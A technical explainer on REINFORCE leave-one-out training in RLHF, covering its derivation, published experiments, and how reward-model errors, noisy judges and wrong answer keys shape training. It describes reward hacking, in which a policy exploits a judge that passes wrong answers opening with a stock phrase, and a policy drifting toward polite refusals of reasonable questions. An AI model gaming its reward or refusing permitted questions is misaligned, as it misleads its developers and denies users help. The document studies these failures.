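# Leave-one-out policy-gradient training from a reward model: how reward quality and sample diversity cause failures, and how to detect them

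## How leave-one-out policy-gradient training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It first uses many of these judgements to build a numerical score for responses, then trains the model to produce responses that score well. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is one algorithm for the second step. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes a response more likely if it scored above the average of the others and less likely if it scored below.

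In this training, a language model is a probability distribution over responses, called a policy in reinforcement learning. The model writes a response y to a prompt x one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### The three stages

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which applied RLOO to RLHF, uses a three-stage pipeline. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with written responses and learns to predict the response tokens. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy.

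The second stage produces the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). Usually it is itself a language model with one extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score. Its training data are triples: a prompt, the response that a human (or an AI) judge preferred, y₊, and the response that the judge rejected, y₋. To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how judges choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

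$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from an older theory of choice. Suppose a judge perceives the true worth of each response plus some random error, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of each choice is exactly the one above. Training then maximises the probability of the choices that judges actually made, which amounts to minimising

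$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by the same amount, so the pairs that the reward model orders wrongly have the most influence on training.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted preference. Since both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore need not mean that the first response is better. The loss trains the reward model to compare responses to the same prompt, and the leave-one-out method requires only those comparisons.

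In the third stage the policy trains against the reward model. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy. The score r is a proxy reward. It stands in for the ground truth reward, meaning the quality that people actually want, which nobody can compute during training. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy, and β sets its price. Ahmadian and colleagues regard the penalty as crucial, because a policy that trains on the score alone loses coherence. (With it, the ideal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β).)

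The Kullback-Leibler divergence in the penalty is just the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π_θ/π_ref). One can therefore charge each response for its own share and work with a single shaped reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy receives a penalty of 2.3β, or 0.23 points when β is 0.1. A response that has become less likely receives a small bonus.

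### From the objective to the update

Training needs the gradient of the expected shaped reward, the direction in which to move the parameters. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over all possible responses of π_θ(y)R(y), and the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta R(y)$$

The second term appears because the KL charge inside R depends on the policy. It equals −β times the sum of π∇log π, which is the sum of ∇π. Probabilities always sum to 1, so that sum is zero and the term disappears. For the first term, the identity ∇π = π∇log π turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses:

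$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The algorithm estimates it by sampling a response and finding the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely, then steps in that direction in proportion to the reward. This doesn't require differentiating the reward model. Because the second term vanishes, software doesn't have to differentiate the KL penalty either. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, describes computing the penalty without tracking gradients and subtracting it from the score.

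As it stands the estimate is very noisy. Suppose every response to some prompt scores between 8 and 9. Whatever the policy samples gets a strong push upwards, and the slightly stronger push for the 9 only shows after a great many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. That leaves the average gradient alone, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

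Moving b outside the sum is valid only if b does not depend on the sampled response y. The baseline b can depend on the prompt, and a good one does, because it should be close to the policy's typical reward on that prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, trains a second large network to predict that typical reward.

RLOO reads it off other samples instead. For each prompt it draws a group of k responses from the current policy, and the baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other k − 1. The result is the estimator that Ahmadian and colleagues took over from a 2019 workshop paper by Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling:

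$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_i|x), \qquad A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

A_i is the advantage of response i. Its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its size sets how much. The responses are drawn independently, so the other k − 1 rewards carry no information about y_i, and the proof above applies to each response.

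The proof requires on-policy samples, meaning samples from the current policy, but real runs deviate from this slightly. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps on each batch of responses, so the second step used samples from a policy one step out of date. When a run takes several steps per batch, Hugging Face corrects for the outdated samples with the ratio of new to old probabilities, and caps that ratio.

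The advantage has a second form that is easier to reason with. Write m for the mean reward of the whole group. The other rewards add up to km − R_i, so

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{km - R_i}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(R_i - m)$$

Leaving a response out of its own baseline is thus the same as subtracting the full group mean from its reward and multiplying the result by k/(k − 1), where k is the group size. Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, the documentation of another training library, gives both forms and states that including the response in the mean would bias the estimate. That is correct, but the bias is mild. It scales the expected gradient by (k − 1)/k, or three quarters for a group of four, without changing its direction, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

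The identity also shows how close RLOO is to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the related method that became popular for training models to reason. GRPO in its usual form subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation s. For the same rewards,

$$A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - m}{s} = \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}}{s}$$

The division by s is the difference that matters for how the scores affect the policy. Standard GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term with its own gradient, while RLOO includes it in the reward. Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has the same advantages as RLOO up to the constant factor. Experimental results on Dr. GRPO should therefore apply to RLOO more reliably than results on standard GRPO.

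### A group of four

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and their rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.0. The baseline for the first response is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.0)/3 = 0.333, so its advantage is 0.667. The other advantages can be calculated the same way, or by subtracting the mean of all four rewards from each reward and multiplying the result by 4/3. Here the mean is 0.5 and the differences are 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. In the GRPO column below, s is the population standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.412 here.

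| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.667, 0.4, −0.4, −0.667 | 1.21, 0.73, −0.73, −1.21 |
| The same, plus 5 | 0.667, 0.4, −0.4, −0.667 | 1.21, 0.73, −0.73, −1.21 |
| The same, times 10 | 6.67, 4, −4, −6.67 | 1.21, 0.73, −0.73, −1.21 |
| The same, times 0.1 | 0.067, 0.04, −0.04, −0.067 | 1.21, 0.73, −0.73, −1.21 |

Adding 5 to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, because the baseline also rises by 5. The prompt-specific constants that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined therefore don't affect the update. The update doesn't depend on absolute quality either. Four excellent responses and four dreadful ones get the same advantages if the gaps between their rewards are the same. Because the advantages always sum to zero, at least one response in an excellent group still has its probability pushed down, unless all the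 rewards are equal, in which case every advantage is zero. The constant does have to be the same for the whole group, so a reward model that adds half a point only to long responses will shift the advantages in any group that mixes long and short ones.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant, by contrast, multiplies the RLOO update by the same constant. A prompt therefore affects training more when the reward model's scores for its responses are spread widely than when they are close together. GRPO removes most of this difference by dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards.

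In practice, multiplying the rewards of all prompts by ten has much less effect than the table suggests, because AdamW, the optimiser that Zeng and colleagues treat as the default, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The weight of one prompt relative to another still matters. The table also assumes that the whole shaped reward is scaled. Multiplying only the reward model's score by ten, with β unchanged, cuts the penalty for drifting from the reference policy to a tenth of its previous size relative to the score.

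With two responses per group, the advantages are R₁ − R₂ and R₂ − R₁, so the update raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one with equal weight, in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues note that this is the loss used by simpler contrastive methods, weighted by the reward gap.

### The 2024 experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues set out to show that RLHF does not need the complexity of PPO. PPO keeps up to four models in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the network that predicts rewards) and treats each token as a separate decision. Because the reward model scores only finished responses, they argued that training can treat the whole response as a single decision, as REINFORCE does.

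They also argued that REINFORCE is less noisy for language than critics had long claimed, because training starts from a very strong fine-tuned model. In their measurements on a Llama model, after the first token of a response, about 60% of the probability at each step was on the single most likely token and over 90% was on the top 16. With so few likely tokens, the gradient varies less. When they ran PPO with settings that traded noise against bias, the setting with the most noise and no bias earned the highest reward. The concentration of probability also means that several responses to one prompt may be very similar, which is a problem for a method that learns from their differences.

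For the main comparison they used two datasets: TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts and has 93,000 preference pairs, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), with 112,000. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on both and the 7-billion-parameter Llama on HH only. β was 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue. Besides PPO, the rivals were direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, and RAFT, which samples k responses and fine-tunes on the best one. GPT-4 then compared each model's output on 1,000 test prompts with the response in the dataset. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won:

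| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO leads in every column, but some of the margins are weak evidence. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone is around one and a half points on each figure, so RLOO's 64.1 against RAFT's 63.3 is close to a tie. The 32-point lead over PPO on Llama looks suspiciously large. That PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), the post that announced RLOO in the company's training library TRL, reports win rates only competitive with PPO's, with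 50 to 70% less GPU memory and training two to three times as fast. The benefit of larger groups is also uncertain. Going from two samples to four raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3 to 61.9, and lowered it on HH with Pythia.

RLOO was also more robust than RAFT when Ahmadian and colleagues raised β or added random noise to the rewards. At a β of 0.25 or more, RAFT got a lower reward than RLOO and still drifted further from the reference policy.

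The paper reported the following diversity results for the Llama models on HH. Diversity-2 measures how varied the two-word sequences in the text are, and perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the human-preferred responses, so lower perplexity is better.

| Method | Mean length (tokens) | Perplexity | Diversity-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 40.4 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 47.2 | 27.2 | 0.50 |
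| RAFT, k = 2 | 52.8 | 28.9 | 0.47 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 58.6 | 29.2 | 0.44 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 60.6 | 27.6 | 0.43 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 62.4 | 30.1 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 33.8 | 0.39 |

Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that RLOO maintains fluency and diversity while it gains reward. The perplexity column supports the claim about fluency. The diversity column is weak evidence for the claim about diversity, because the figures fall from PPO to DPO in the same order as responses get longer, and longer texts repeat more word pairs whatever the algorithm. The table also has no row for the model before reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether training reduced diversity. Their evaluation by default took the most likely token at each step, which yields one fixed response per prompt. The figures therefore do not measure whether a policy still gives varied responses when one samples the same prompt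 repeatedly, which is the variety RLOO relies on.

Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their work. They did not study over-optimisation of the reward model, where the proxy reward keeps rising but true quality does not. They also relied on GPT-4's judgements without checking them against human ones, and took each win rate from the checkpoint with the highest test reward. Their 2024 results show that RLOO raises a reward model's score efficiently and that GPT-4 tends to judge the outputs favourably, but they don't show what happens when the reward model is wrong.

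### Where RLOO stands now

RLOO remains in the standard toolkits, though seldom as the first choice. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists it with GRPO among the library's stable trainers and describes large parts of the two implementations as duplicated almost line for line. The same post lists RLOO among the methods of two competing libraries, OpenRLHF and veRL. Hugging Face's *TRL* overview now labels PPO, by contrast, "experimental". Swift offers RLOO as a setting in its GRPO trainer, with GRPO as the default. These sources don't count training runs, so RLOO's share of them is unknown.

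The source of the reward has changed more. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer. The opening example in Hugging Face's RLOO documentation trains on maths problems with an accuracy check. Lambert adds that developers switch off the KL penalty in many runs that use such checkers. Learned reward models are still used where no program can check the result, as with tone, helpfulness or the quality of a summary, and there the policy depends on a score that may be wrong.

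The RLOO update depends on the policy's own probabilities, the scores, and which responses were sampled in the group. If the scores barely differ, or the responses are nearly identical, the advantages shrink towards zero and learning stalls. A response that is never sampled can't get a positive advantage, however good it is, while sampled responses that score well become more frequent in the next round. If this continues long enough, it leads to diversity collapse, where the policy concentrates on a few kinds of response although others are just as good. If the reward model gives high scores to the wrong responses, the update reinforces them as it would good ones. This leads to reward hacking, where the proxy reward goes up while the ground truth reward stalls or falls.

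## Which reward errors harm training

A reward error occurs when a response's score differs from its ground truth reward. Reward models are usually tested on ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better response higher. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error's effect on policy-gradient training depends on how likely the policy is to write the response and how the response's score compares with the policy's current average. Many errors have little effect, and some speed up learning.

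### How quickly a response gains probability

The theory describes a simplified policy answering a single prompt. Each possible response y has a number z_y, its logit, which determines its probability:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

Adding 1 to a response's logit multiplies its probability relative to any other response by e, about 2.7. To see how training moves the logits, take the REINFORCE gradient from the previous section and differentiate with respect to z_y. The derivative of log π(y′) is 1 − π(y) if y′ is the response y itself, and −π(y) if it is any other response. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

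$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,r(y') = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where V is the policy's average reward and t is training time, meaning the number of small steps times their size. So a response's logit grows at its probability times its advantage. The expected RLOO update follows the same formula.

The result rests on strong assumptions. The policy is "linear softmax", meaning that each response has a fixed list of features, its logit is a weighted sum of them, and training changes only the weights. The short formula above also needs the features of different responses to be unrelated (orthonormal vectors), so that training on one response leaves the logits of the others unchanged. It ​also assumes exact gradients, a single prompt, and no KL penalty. Real language models violate these assumptions most seriously by sharing parameters across responses, so training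 on one response also changes the logits of similar ones. Shang and colleagues give a longer formula for that case, with an extra term for every pair of similar responses.

### Errors that usually do little

A wrong score usually does little harm if it is still below the policy's average reward. The response's advantage is negative, so its logit falls. Exact gradient steps never lower the average in this setting, so the advantage stays negative for the rest of training. Scoring the response −0.9 instead of −0.2 changes only how fast it disappears. The error does cause harm if the response is the best one, because training then suppresses the response it should produce. It can also cause harm if the response shares features with highly scored responses, because reinforcing them can raise its probability too.

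Errors on improbable responses also tend to be benign, because the formula multiplies the advantage by the probability. With equal advantages, a response of probability one in a million moves its own logit 100,000 times more slowly than a response of probability 0.1. This holds even with exact gradients, where every possible response contributes to every update, so it isn't just because rare responses are seldom sampled.

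This second result holds only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues compare a run on the true rewards with a run on rewards that are wrong for some set of responses. They prove that the two policies stay close up to time T if the set starts with a small enough probability, but the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with T. If the features have length 1 and the errors are at most 1 in size, keeping the policies within 0.01 of each other up to T = 1 requires a starting probability below one in a million. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Each further unit of time divides the permitted starting probability by about 22,000. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a long run in which a rare bad response has the highest score. The next example shows that a rare good response can become more probable until it dominates, and the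 same formula applies to a rare bad one.

The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. According to the theory, scores can also do harm in a less obvious way.

### The pull of mediocre responses

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses. The best has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.30, and a bad one has reward −1 and probability 0.69. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.69 = −0.44. The last two columns below show the same calculation with the mediocre response's reward changed to −1, which lowers the average to −0.98.

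| Response | Probability | Advantage | Logit growth | Advantage, mediocre at −1 | Logit growth, mediocre at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.0144 | 1.98 | 0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.3720 | −0.02 | −0.0060 |
| Bad | 0.69 | −0.56 | −0.3864 | −0.02 | −0.0138 |

With the true rewards, the best response has the largest advantage, but the mediocre one's logit grows about 26 times as fast because the policy samples it thirty times as often. At first both gain at the expense of the bad response, and the best response's probability rises to about 0.011. But because probabilities must sum to 1, the mediocre response's growth then pushes the best one down. By the time the mediocre response has reached 0.7, the best is back at 0.01 and falling. Soon nearly every response is the mediocre one, the average reward is close to 0.8, and all the terms in the formula are tiny.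 In a real RLOO run, almost all the rewards in each group would then be equal, and equal rewards give no response an advantage.

With the mediocre response at −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, so only its logit rises. In a numerical solution of the formula, its probability reaches one half after about 35 units of training time. With the true rewards, its probability first falls below 0.001 and then takes more than 10,000 units to reach one half. The wrong score for the mediocre response therefore makes learning hundreds of times faster, measured by the true reward. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error.

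Their theorem generalizes the claim. It considers one best response, one mediocre response that is better than the policy's average, and bad responses that all have the same low reward. If the best response is rare enough at the start, the mediocre response can cause an arbitrarily long delay. The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad responses must start with a total probability between 0.04 and 0.08, and the best response must start below roughly one in a million. The three-response case above illustrates the formula but lies outside the theorem's range.

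The proven gap is also smaller than the one in the example. If the best response starts with probability p, training takes time at least proportional to p to the power −14/13 with the true rewards, and at most proportional to 1/p with the mediocre response marked down. Ignoring constants, p must shrink more than 8,000-fold to double the guaranteed ratio between these times. The theorem proves that the stall exists, but simulations give a better idea of its size. In simulations with the same three reward levels, Shang and colleagues found that the policy first settled on the mediocre response and stayed there longer when the best response was rarer. They report similar trends with sampled gradients instead of exact ones.

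This does not justify lowering the score of every decent response. The best response must keep its high score, and somebody would have to know which responses are merely decent. The effect also depends on how similar the responses are. If the mediocre and best responses share features, making one more likely also makes the other more likely. When they are extremely similar, the policy may need the mediocre response to have a middling score in order to reach the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best response.

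The same mathematics shows that a second kind of reward error can harm training without reward hacking. If the roles of the true and proxy rewards are swapped, the response that scores 0.8 is actually worthless, such as a polite refusal to a reasonable question. The best response still has the highest score, so a policy that fully maximised the proxy reward would give that response. But a policy that often refuses and seldom answers well will drift towards refusing and stay there for a long time. The proxy reward rises and then levels off, while the true quality stays below it.

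### When partly correct answers get partial credit

The same question arises in practice when deciding whether to reward partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues tested this with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They added two instructions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of a set of general prompts. Every prompt in a dataset had the same pair. One run gave 0.5 points for each instruction followed, while the other gave 1 point for following both and 0 otherwise.

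In one dataset, the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other. With partial credit it learned only the easier instruction, but with the all-or-nothing reward it learned both. In a second dataset, where the model initially followed the two instructions about equally often, both rewards worked well. These results fit the theory, in which a response that follows only the easier instruction counts as likely but mediocre.

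The rule has exceptions. In further runs, the same team found cases where one instruction started out far easier than the other, but the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward also needs some fully correct responses to reinforce. If these almost never occur, every group scores zero and the model doesn't change. Shang and colleagues cite work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better on such tasks than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

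The experiment used GRPO, but the stall should also occur with RLOO and could be harder to escape. If seven responses in a group of eight earn 0.5 and one follows both instructions and earns 1, RLOO gives the successful response an advantage of 0.5, half of what it would get if the other seven earned 0. GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.6 in either case, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. No published run tests this comparison directly.

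### Random noise averages out

The errors so far have been consistent: the same response gets the same wrong score every time. Random noise behaves differently. Suppose that each reward arrives with its own error, R_i + ε_i, where the errors are independent of each other and of the responses, with mean zero and variance σ². The leave-one-out advantage becomes

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \varepsilon_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\varepsilon_j$$

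The added terms average to zero whatever the policy sampled, so the expected gradient is exactly the same as without noise. The price is extra variance in each advantage. The response's own error contributes σ², and the mean of the k − 1 other errors contributes σ²/(k − 1), which makes

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k-1} = \sigma^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

This is 2σ² with two responses per group and 1.33σ² with four, and it never falls below σ² however large the group is. Larger groups still help because the update averages over all the responses, so the variance that the noise adds to the whole gradient estimate falls in proportion to 1/(k − 1).

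A single update can still be badly wrong. In the earlier group with rewards 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.0, the top response had an advantage of 0.667. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each reward gives that advantage a standard deviation of 1.15, so the update lowers the probability of the best response in about 28% of cases. Learning then depends on using many prompts and small steps so that the errors cancel.

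Ahmadian and colleagues used this kind of noise in the test where RLOO proved more robust than RAFT. They added normally distributed noise with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5 to the reward model's output during training, and tracked the reward without the noise. That reward fell for both methods, but far more for RAFT at standard deviations of 3 and 5. RAFT is more sensitive because it trains with full weight on whichever response scores higher. If two responses truly differ by 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the better one scores higher only 59% of the time, so RAFT's average update is nearly an even mixture of the two. RLOO weights each response by the reward gap, which is still 1 on average.

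The test supports a narrow claim. The results are training curves, and the yardstick is the reward model's own score before the noise, so the experiment cannot show what happens when that score is itself mistaken. A trained reward model is also normally deterministic. Its errors are a fixed function e(x, y) of the prompt and the response, and sampling the same response again brings the same error again. The expected gradient is then

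$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r + e)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e]$$

where r here stands for the true reward. Training increases the error along with the quality wherever the policy can find responses that the reward model overrates. More samples only estimate this combined gradient more precisely. Idiosyncratic errors can partly cancel across many different responses, but a general preference for long answers will not.

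### A judge that is sometimes wrong

For mathematics and code, the reward is often just pass or fail. Let c(y) be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A judge, which may be a program or another language model, passes a correct response with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). If its errors depend on nothing except correctness, the expected reward of a response is

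$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid y] = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,c(y) = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,c(y)$$

with J = TPR − FPR. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the same relation in different notation. The constant FPR is the same for every response, so the leave-one-out baseline removes it. What remains is J times the true advantage, and the expected RLOO gradient is exactly J times the gradient from a perfect judge.

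A judge that passes 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so training moves in the right direction at 70% of the speed it would with a perfect judge. When J is zero, the judge's verdicts give no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high J. If 90% of the responses are wrong, a judge that fails every response is 90% accurate but has a J of zero.

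In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) build a theory of GRPO on this quantity. They find that when J is above zero, the probability p that the policy gives a wrong answer falls steadily towards zero. Noise that keeps J above zero therefore affects how fast the policy learns but not the outcome. In GRPO, the gap between the expected advantages of correct and wrong responses is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In RLOO, the gap is J.

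Their experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The correct verdict came from unit tests, and the researchers flipped it at random at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the results were as follows:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
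|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for so small a negative value, and Rad and colleagues suggest that the limit on response length contributed. As the model deteriorated, it may have written longer responses that exceeded the limit. The software gave those zero reward whether or not they were on the right track, which would have lowered the effective J further. It is still a prediction that the noisy runs would eventually reach the same final accuracy as the clean one, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisy runs well behind.

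Rad and colleagues take the better result with false negatives, in the two rows at J = 0.3, as support for their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, faster convergence when there are no false negatives. Their equation for the early phase does fit. When the policy solves only 12.8% of problems, a judge that makes only false negatives gives rewards that are nearly all zero. Their standard deviation is small, and GRPO enlarges the advantages by dividing by it. By this equation, learning is about 2.3 times as fast as with false positives only, but the order reverses once the policy solves more than half the problems. For RLOO the expected speed is the same in both cases, although the many false positives make the updates noisier at first. The observed gap is only 1.4 percentage points, or about eight validation problems.

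With a KL penalty, however, a noisy judge lowers the accuracy the policy eventually reaches. The ideal policy under the penalty, as given in the previous section, is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). A noisy judge replaces r with J times the true reward and leaves β unchanged, so a J of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and β is 0.5. A perfect judge then leads to 88% correct responses and a judge with a J of 0.5 leads to 73%, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues likewise find that with a penalty the policy settles at an intermediate point that depends on J.

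The assumption that errors depend only on correctness often fails. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges passed 35 to 67% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers, 5% of ordinary wrong ones and 60% of wrong ones with the phrase. While the phrase is rare, J is close to 0.85, which looks excellent. On a hard problem, though, the policy seldom finds the correct answer but can easily add the phrase. Wrong answers with the phrase then become the likely responses with middling scores that Shang and colleagues warn about on theoretical grounds. As these answers spread, J falls towards 0.3.

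### Wrong answer keys

In 2025, several papers reported that training on checkable answers still works with very bad data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that one of them, *Spurious Rewards*, trained on maths problems whose reference answers were supposedly all wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, was within 5% of what clean data gave. Another, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported large gains with up to 40% of the rewards flipped at random.

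Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answers that a language model had generated for the first dataset. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program didn't recognise the same answer in a different format. Using GPT-5 Pro, a second model as judge, and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

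They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned-up wrong answers. Accuracy was 9.0% lower than with correct answers on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems. It was no better than in a run that rewarded any response with its final answer in the required box, right or wrong. This helps to explain the earlier optimism, because a model can gain on a benchmark just by learning the expected format. An improvement over the untrained model therefore doesn't show that it learned any mathematics from the wrong answers. Even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5%, and the drop grew as the share rose.

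These results are consistent with the theory of J because the two kinds of noise differ. If a judge flips 40% of verdicts at random, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on every question. A correct answer still earns more than a wrong one on average, so training on enough samples can still favor correct answers. A wrong answer key causes the same error every time its question is graded. Correct answers to that question always fail, so TPR is zero, and responses that match the wrong key pass, which makes J negative.

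An average over the dataset hides this. Suppose half the answer keys are wrong and 20% of the incorrect responses to those questions match the wrong key. If the policy is equally good on both halves, the overall TPR is 50%, the overall FPR is 10% and J is 0.4, which looks acceptable. Random flips with the same J would slow learning on every question, but with wrong keys the judge is perfect on half the questions and has a J of −0.2 on the other half. The outcome then depends on which of the behaviors learned from each half generalize to new problems.

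The formula for logit growth suggests that these wrong answers did so much damage because they were the model's own mistakes, to which the policy already gave a high probability. The average training reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, was 9% lower. The runs with random numbers as answer keys were the worst of all, ending 6.7 to 27.8% below the untrained model. By the same reasoning, they should have been nearly harmless, because the policy would almost never produce those numbers. Part of the reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a single accidental match in a group of 16 an advantage of almost 4, compared with 1 in RLOO. Whether RLOO would avoid the collapse is an open question.

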